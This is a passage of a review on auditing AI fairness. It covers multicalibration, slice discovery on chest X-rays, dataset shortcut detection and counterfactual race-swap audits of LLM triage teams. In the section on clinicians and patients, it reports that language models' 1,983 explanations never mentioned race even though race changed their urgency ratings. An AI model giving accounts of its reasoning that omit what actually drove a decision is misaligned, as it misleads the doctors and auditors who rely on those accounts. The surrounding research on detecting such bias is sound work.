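Tax and colleagues report that engineers at Meta struggled to name the groups they should protect. MCGrad, the method they developed there, needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country. It adds the existing model's score to the list and trains a series of small decision trees to correct the remaining errors. A tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are under 25 and whether their score is above 60%, so each branch covers a group within a score range. MCGrad repeats the process on the corrected scores. It stops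 when another round wouldn't improve predictions on data it has set aside, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model's scores unchanged.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error across a very large set of groups by an average of 56%, compared with 1% for the 2018 algorithm. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the 2018 algorithm by 36%, even though only the 2018 algorithm was given the list.

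Meta also tested MCGrad on 27 models in live use, and on 24 of them it significantly outperformed a standard method that corrects calibration only for the whole population. On another platform, it improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7% of 120 models and overall calibration for 86%. Some models got worse, often because engineers had trained and tested them on different populations.

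These are strong results for a fairness method, since companies often fear that such methods will reduce accuracy. However, the production figures measure performance over all users, so they do not show which groups benefited or whether any group had been treated badly before. Tax and colleagues also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the population changes after training.

In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) measure progress on multicalibration by dividing each group's error by the error that chance alone would tend to produce, then reporting the largest result. They found that without the division, the measure consisted mainly of noise from small groups.

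### What multicalibration does not cover

The guarantee applies only to groups in the collection. A model that is multicalibrated by age and sex can still be badly wrong for dialysis patients if nobody recorded dialysis. MCGrad has the same limit, because its trees can split the data only by the characteristics on its list.

The guarantee also applies only to the outcome as recorded. Even if the care program's cost predictions had been multicalibrated for every group in the hospital, its Black patients would still have been sicker than white patients with the same score. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) relaxes the usual requirement that every record have a correct label. For example, a hospital may know who has a diagnosis but not which of the other patients are ill. The method can still estimate multicalibration error if the hospital knows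 what share of all patients is ill and the diagnosed patients are typical of ill patients generally. The hospital most needs this check when doctors miss more cases in one group than in another, but in that case the second condition fails.

### Getting the group labels

All of these methods require data on who belongs to which group. Mahamadou and colleagues note that hospitals do not reliably record housing or language, and even basic demographic data are often missing. They recommend adding standard fields, such as whether a patient used an interpreter, and asking staff and patients which fields matter most for a given tool.

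Categories also differ between datasets. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review of 60 fairness papers that found 14 different ways of classifying race, none of which matched the US census. Mitchell and colleagues advise developers to use labels people choose for themselves, or to state clearly that the labels record how others perceive them.

Developers without group labels sometimes estimate them from other data, such as census figures. Mistakes in these estimates usually make an accuracy gap look smaller. Suppose a model is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the estimated label is wrong for a fifth of each. The model's accuracy will be 86% for people labeled A and 74% for people labeled B, so a 20-point gap looks like 12 points. If the mistakes are more common among people for whom the model works badly, the distortion could be larger, or the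 gap could look bigger than it is.

The law can also restrict this testing. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not covered by this rule, so they are easier to test. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations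 that use them.

A legal exception does not oblige anyone to reveal their ethnicity or religion. People who distrust an institution may be the least willing to answer. If the model also works worse for them, a test on those who did answer will make the model look better than it is.

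## Finding failures that group accuracy figures miss

The tests in the previous section need a list of groups, or at least recorded characteristics from which software can build groups. They cannot find a failure among patients who share an unrecorded characteristic. Accuracy figures can also miss unequal treatment of known groups. Suppose two equally ill patients both belong at level 3 on a five-level scale of urgency, and a model puts one at level 2 and the other at level 4. The model is equally accurate for both, since it is off by one level each time, but one of them will see a doctor much sooner.

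### Grouping cases without labels

Slice discovery is the search for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, when no label marks those groups. It grew out of the kind of clustering that researchers used to study hidden stratification, and it usually has four steps:

1. Turn each case into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases have similar numbers. For images, the numbers usually come from a separate model trained on a large collection of pictures and captions.
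2. Cluster the cases by their vectors together with the tested model's predictions or errors.
3. Describe each cluster, either by checking which recorded details are unusually common in it or by asking someone to look at examples.
4. Check on new cases that the model really does worse there.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied this to 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that looks for an enlarged heart. Their clustering program looks for the clusters under which the data are most probable. For each image and cluster, it calculates

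P(cluster) × P(vector | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster)^γ.

If γ is zero, the program groups images only by their appearance. The larger γ is, the more it groups them by what the model predicted for them.

The researchers trained the model on 80% of the images, formed 15 clusters from another 10%, and assigned the remaining 22,281 images to those clusters. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as age, race and other illnesses. The table shows some of the clusters. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model classifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy.

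| Cluster | What the images had in common | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | | 47% | 94% | 87% |
| A5 | High scores from the model | 98% | 2% | 61% |
| A10 | Pacemakers, high scores, taken from behind | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 10% | 95% | 89% |
| A4 | Tubes or other devices | 39% | 96% | 89% |
| A14 | Tubes or other devices | 15% | 98% | 91% |
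| A6 | Nothing identifiable | 22% | 96% | 88% |

Accuracy alone would have made cluster A0 look slightly better than average. Few of these men had an enlarged heart, so the model could be right about most of them while detecting only one in ten of those who did. That detection rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but even 20% would be poor.

Cluster A5 is less of a discovery because the program used the model's predictions to group images, so it could gather those the model had flagged. In a cluster of flagged images, the model finds nearly every ill patient, clears almost no one, and has an accuracy close to the share of patients who are ill, about 61% here. A developer could have learned much the same from the share of flagged patients who are ill. Across the other clusters, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, hardly wider than the range for the labeled groups. A5 was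 also the only cluster with a significantly different AUC. The clusters still differ far more than the labeled groups in the share of ill patients the model finds, though grouping by prediction probably explains part of that too.

### Clusters that nobody can explain

Clusters A4 and A14 both contain many patients with tubes or other devices, yet the model finds 39% of the ill patients in one and 15% in the other. Nothing in the records explains the difference. This dataset has unusually rich records, so a typical hospital would have even less information to explain such a gap.

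The clusters also depend on the model that produces the vectors. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced their general image model with one trained on medical images, the gaps were about as large but the clusters were different. They now included a group of older patients in which the model being tested found 17% of enlarged hearts, and several groups with lung disease. A hospital that runs the program only once may therefore miss some of the groups its model fails.

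Some failures may have no description that makes sense to a doctor. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) clustered images by their balance of coarse shading and fine detail rather than by what they showed. The model's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and shares of ill patients, sometimes almost twice as much. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation.

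Even when a cluster is unexplained, the software can detect that a new image belongs to it, so the hospital can send that image to a radiologist, as Bissoto and colleagues recommend. But the developer does not know what to fix, and nobody can tell the patients why the model works badly for them.

Another approach is to choose understandable characteristics first and estimate them from the image when the records lack them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for characteristics such as age, sex and image quality, using a small set of images with full records to correct the estimates. On photographs of the eye, the characteristic most closely tied to failure was age. The method's groups matched the true age groups for 83.3% of images, compared with about 37% for two methods that cluster without named characteristics. On chest X-rays, one of those two methods matched the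 direction of the X-ray for 84.2% of images, compared with 70.5% for the method in *Beyond Metadata*. Full records for only 2–5% of the eye images were enough to get most of the benefit. The approach helps hospitals with incomplete records, but somebody still has to think of the relevant characteristic.

### False discoveries

A program that looks for similar cases with many errors can pick out a group on which the model performs no worse than usual. Suppose a model recognises 90% of stop signs in all weather, including snow. If it makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 snowy photographs, the program may put 20 of them in one cluster, and anyone who looks at the cluster will wrongly conclude that the model can't cope with snow.

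In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people correctly identify where a model fails. They showed clusters of everyday photographs to 15 computing students, who wrote down where they thought an object-recognition model was failing. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

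| What the students saw | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Clusters from the program Domino | 73% |
| Clusters from the program PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Randomly chosen mistakes | 35% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random mistakes. Clusters that looked coherent were no more likely to reveal a real failure than clusters in general. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the clusters from the two programs. Three students looked at each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters.

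Checking new cases therefore has two parts. A developer can confirm that a cluster has many errors by assigning new images to it, as Bissoto and colleagues did. To confirm the description, the developer must collect cases that fit it, whether or not the program puts them in the cluster. In the pacemaker cluster, for example, Bissoto and colleagues suspected that pacemakers were misleading the model. They had pacemaker labels for 200 test images, and the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 70% on the pacemaker cases, the same as on the whole test set. Pacemakers may still matter in combination with something else. Retraining the model to do better on the cluster raised the figure for pacemaker cases to 73.2%, but with so few images the improvement could easily be due to chance.

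Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so it is hard to say how often these programs raise false alarms in general. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) makes this point about earlier evaluations. Researchers can avoid the problem by creating the failure themselves. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained X-ray models with deliberate faults and checked how many of the ten most typical images in the best cluster came from the group affected by the fault.

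When the model had seen very few side views of enlarged hearts, clustering the images alone gave 62%, compared with 30% of all the model's mistakes. Clustering the written details stored with each image gave 91%, but those details already recorded the view. The program did much worse when the training data had wrong labels. Only three of seven combinations of images, reports and stored details beat simply looking at all the mistakes. This is a serious weakness because wrong labels are common in real medical data.

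### Checking the data for shortcuts

A developer can look for trouble before training a model at all. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool for this called G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. It asks two questions about every recorded detail, or attribute. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer:

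utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text itself. An attribute that scores high on both could become a shortcut.

Suppose half of a set of skin images come from a cancer clinic, where 90% show cancer, and half from a general clinic, where 10% do. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty about whether an image shows cancer from 1 bit to 0.47, so the clinic's utility is 0.53 before the tool's adjustments. Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, gives a similar example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. If the cancer clinic has a different camera and often puts a ruler in the picture, a model can learn to predict cancer from the ruler,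 which will be missing from photographs taken at home.

On 25,331 real skin images, the attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of the image and its original height and width, which probably indicate the clinic or camera. Year scored 0.052 for utility and 0.862 for detectability, while sex scored 0.003 and 0.168. To test how much damage a shortcut of that strength could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to cancer about as closely as the year was, and then reversed the link in the test images. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. The test was deliberately extreme, since the pattern is unlikely to reverse completely in a real hospital.

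G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes, so it does not replace slice discovery. A low score also does not mean that the model works equally well for everyone. Skin color had a utility of zero, so it could not serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis in these data, but a model could still do badly on dark skin because its training data included too few examples.

### From matched résumés to counterfactual audits

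When the group is known and accuracy is equal across groups, an auditor can change the group label and see whether the decision changes. Social scientists developed this method to study employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés, randomly assigning each a name common among white or Black Americans. Names such as Emily and Greg brought about 50% more calls from employers than names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The comparison showed discrimination that no single employer's decision could have proved, since any applicant can fail to get a call.

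A counterfactual audit runs a model on copies of one case that differ only in a group label and compares the outputs. Omar and colleagues ran such an audit on emergency cases, using 32 patient backgrounds. Models are easier to test this way than employers, who would notice if the same résumé arrived twice under different names. An auditor can give a model the same case a hundred times, and can also repeat it unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

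### One word in 120 emergency cases

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, used this method on 120 real emergency cases from a hospital database. They wrote a short description of each patient and inserted a single word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five language models rated the urgency of each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

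They also tested whether teams of models correct each other. In each team, five copies of one model gave their own ratings, then revised them twice after reading others' ratings. Each team used one of four structures: every copy read all the others, each read its two neighbors in a ring, each read only the one before it in a chain, or all communicated through a central copy. A final step combined the five ratings into one decision.

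The table compares the Black and White versions of the same cases. The middle columns use the median of the five independent ratings, which the copies gave before reading each other's answers. These columns include 1,440 comparisons for each model.

| Model | Ratings that changed | More urgent for the Black version | More urgent for the White version | Largest average gap in any team's final decisions |
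|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.064 levels |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.069 levels |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.058 levels |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.042 levels |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.061 levels |

All five models usually gave the Black version more urgent care when the rating changed. The teams did not remove the gap. In all 20 combinations of model and structure, the final decisions were on average more urgent for the Black version. A gap of 0.069 is small, equal to about seven patients in every 100 moving up one level while the rest did not move.

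Accuracy barely differed between the Black and White versions of the cases. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, each model's average error differed between the two versions by at most 0.034 of a level, so a test of accuracy by race would have found no problem.

One case shows how discussion among copies of a model can hide the gap. Five copies of Qwen3 assessed a man who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five chose level 3 when he was described as White. When he was described as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but after one round of reading each other's answers, all five chose level 2. Someone who saw only the final record for either version would see a unanimous and reasonable decision.

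Adding an instruction to the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the text used in that step, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Instructing every copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each copy a different version of the patient, described as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, or with no race mentioned. When every copy could read all the others, the gap between the copies given the Black and White versions shrank by 67–94%. In the chain, the gap remained in two models and grew in three. These figures measure disagreement among the copies. The final step used a description without race and made only one decision per patient, so there was no final gap to measure.

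Leaving race out of every description would also remove the gap, and in these cases it barely changed accuracy. The researchers suggest that the more complicated method might be useful when other details reveal a patient's race, but they did not test that.

### What a difference shows

Some of the changed ratings were probably chance. The models chose their words partly at random, and in one case a team rated the White version 4, 3 and 4 in three identical runs. Random changes should go in each direction about equally often, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. Across the five models, 462 changes favored the Black version and 112 the White version. If chance produced all 112 and the same number in the other direction, 350 changes would remain, or about 5% of the comparisons.

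The same 120 patients also appear in every comparison, so the 1,440 results for each model are not independent. Comparisons between team structures are weaker still, because three runs of one team gave gaps ranging from 0.025 to 0.083, a wider spread than the differences between most of the structures. All the cases came from a single emergency-department database.

The audit shows that the models respond to the word "Black", but not whether the man with a fever received too little care as a White patient or too much as a Black one. When the models disagreed with the hospital, they more often rated patients as less urgent, and four of the five models gave answers for the Black version that were slightly closer to the hospital's. Removing the gap by treating everyone like the White version could therefore make care worse for Black patients without improving it for anyone else.

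Wang and colleagues object to a model giving more urgent care to a group that has often received too little, though this may seem harmless or even fair. They object mainly because care would then depend on who the patient is instead of what the patient needs. They also point out that an emergency department has limited staff and that unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. Their main objection is a good one when the difference in care is something nobody chose or can explain. A hospital that wanted to correct past neglect would need to decide to do so openly and show that the change reached patients who needed it.

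An audit that finds no difference can mislead too, because a model may give both versions the same bad answer.

### Whether race can vary alone

A more basic objection is that nobody can change a person's race and keep everything else the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a loan example. A bank rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one who earns more. An auditor who compares only applicants with equal incomes will not count this as unequal treatment by race. But if facing lower pay is part of what it means to be Black in a particular society, the auditor has removed part of what the comparison was supposed to measure.

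Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument about sex. Suppose a hiring model is not given an applicant's sex but favors people who studied mathematics, a subject that society steers men towards and women away from. On their view, the model is not really blind to sex, and changing "male" to "female" on an application would not reveal this.

Naftali Weinberger replies that an experiment can vary the signals of race, even if it cannot vary race itself. This reply works well for the emergency cases. The ratings changed when the researchers changed a word, and a hospital can decide whether it wants the word to have that effect without first settling what race is. The résumé experiment is more doubtful, since a name like Lakisha may also suggest to an employer that the applicant grew up poor.

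The objection is stronger when the audit finds no difference. A model that ignores the word "Black" may still respond to a neighborhood, a type of insurance or a way of speaking. An auditor can vary those too, but then has to decide which of them count as part of race and which are separate reasons for a decision. Auditors can therefore use a counterfactual audit to detect that a system depends on a label, but not to certify that it is free of racial discrimination.

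### What clinicians and patients add

Clinicians can recognise causes of failure that a programmer might not. In Liu, Bhatia and Fetit's experiment, the word that best distinguished one failing cluster was "portable", which seems irrelevant without the knowledge that portable machines take X-rays from the front, the view the researchers had sabotaged. These X-rays also make the heart look larger than it is, so a radiologist would know why they matter to a model that detects enlarged hearts. A radiologist also noticed that another model was detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Interpreting G-AUDIT's scores takes the same kind of judgement, because the scores cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease.

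Expert review has limits. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same cluster. Doctors know more about X-rays than students do about clusters of photographs, but one reader's explanation should still be tested before anyone acts on it. Reviewers also need to see the right comparison. In Wang and colleagues' study, a doctor who read only one version of each patient would have found little to question. The researchers also asked the models for their reasons, but none of the 1,983 explanations they collected mentioned race, even though all came from runs in which the final decisions for the Black and White versions differed. A better method is to show doctors the description without race, ask how urgent the case is, and compare their answer with the model's answers for both versions.

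Patients know things that their doctors don't and that their records leave out, and the interviews at Stanford included them alongside clinicians and developers. Patients can also say whether a form of treatment is acceptable to them. A gay patient may welcome an offer of a mental health assessment or find it insulting, and the hospital can't tell from an accuracy figure which reaction to expect.

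There is little evidence that patients' advice leads to better models, because none of these studies compared models that patients had reviewed with models they had not. A few volunteers also cannot speak for everyone in their group. But even an untested concern, such as the one about patients with limited English, gives the hospital something to check. One of Bissoto and colleagues' clusters contained unusually many patients who needed an interpreter, and the model found 37% of the enlarged hearts in that cluster, compared with 47% overall. Many of those patients also had tubes or other devices, so the lower rate may have nothing to do with language. A hospital that had heard the concern about interpreters would know to look only at patients without devices and compare those who needed an interpreter with those who did not.
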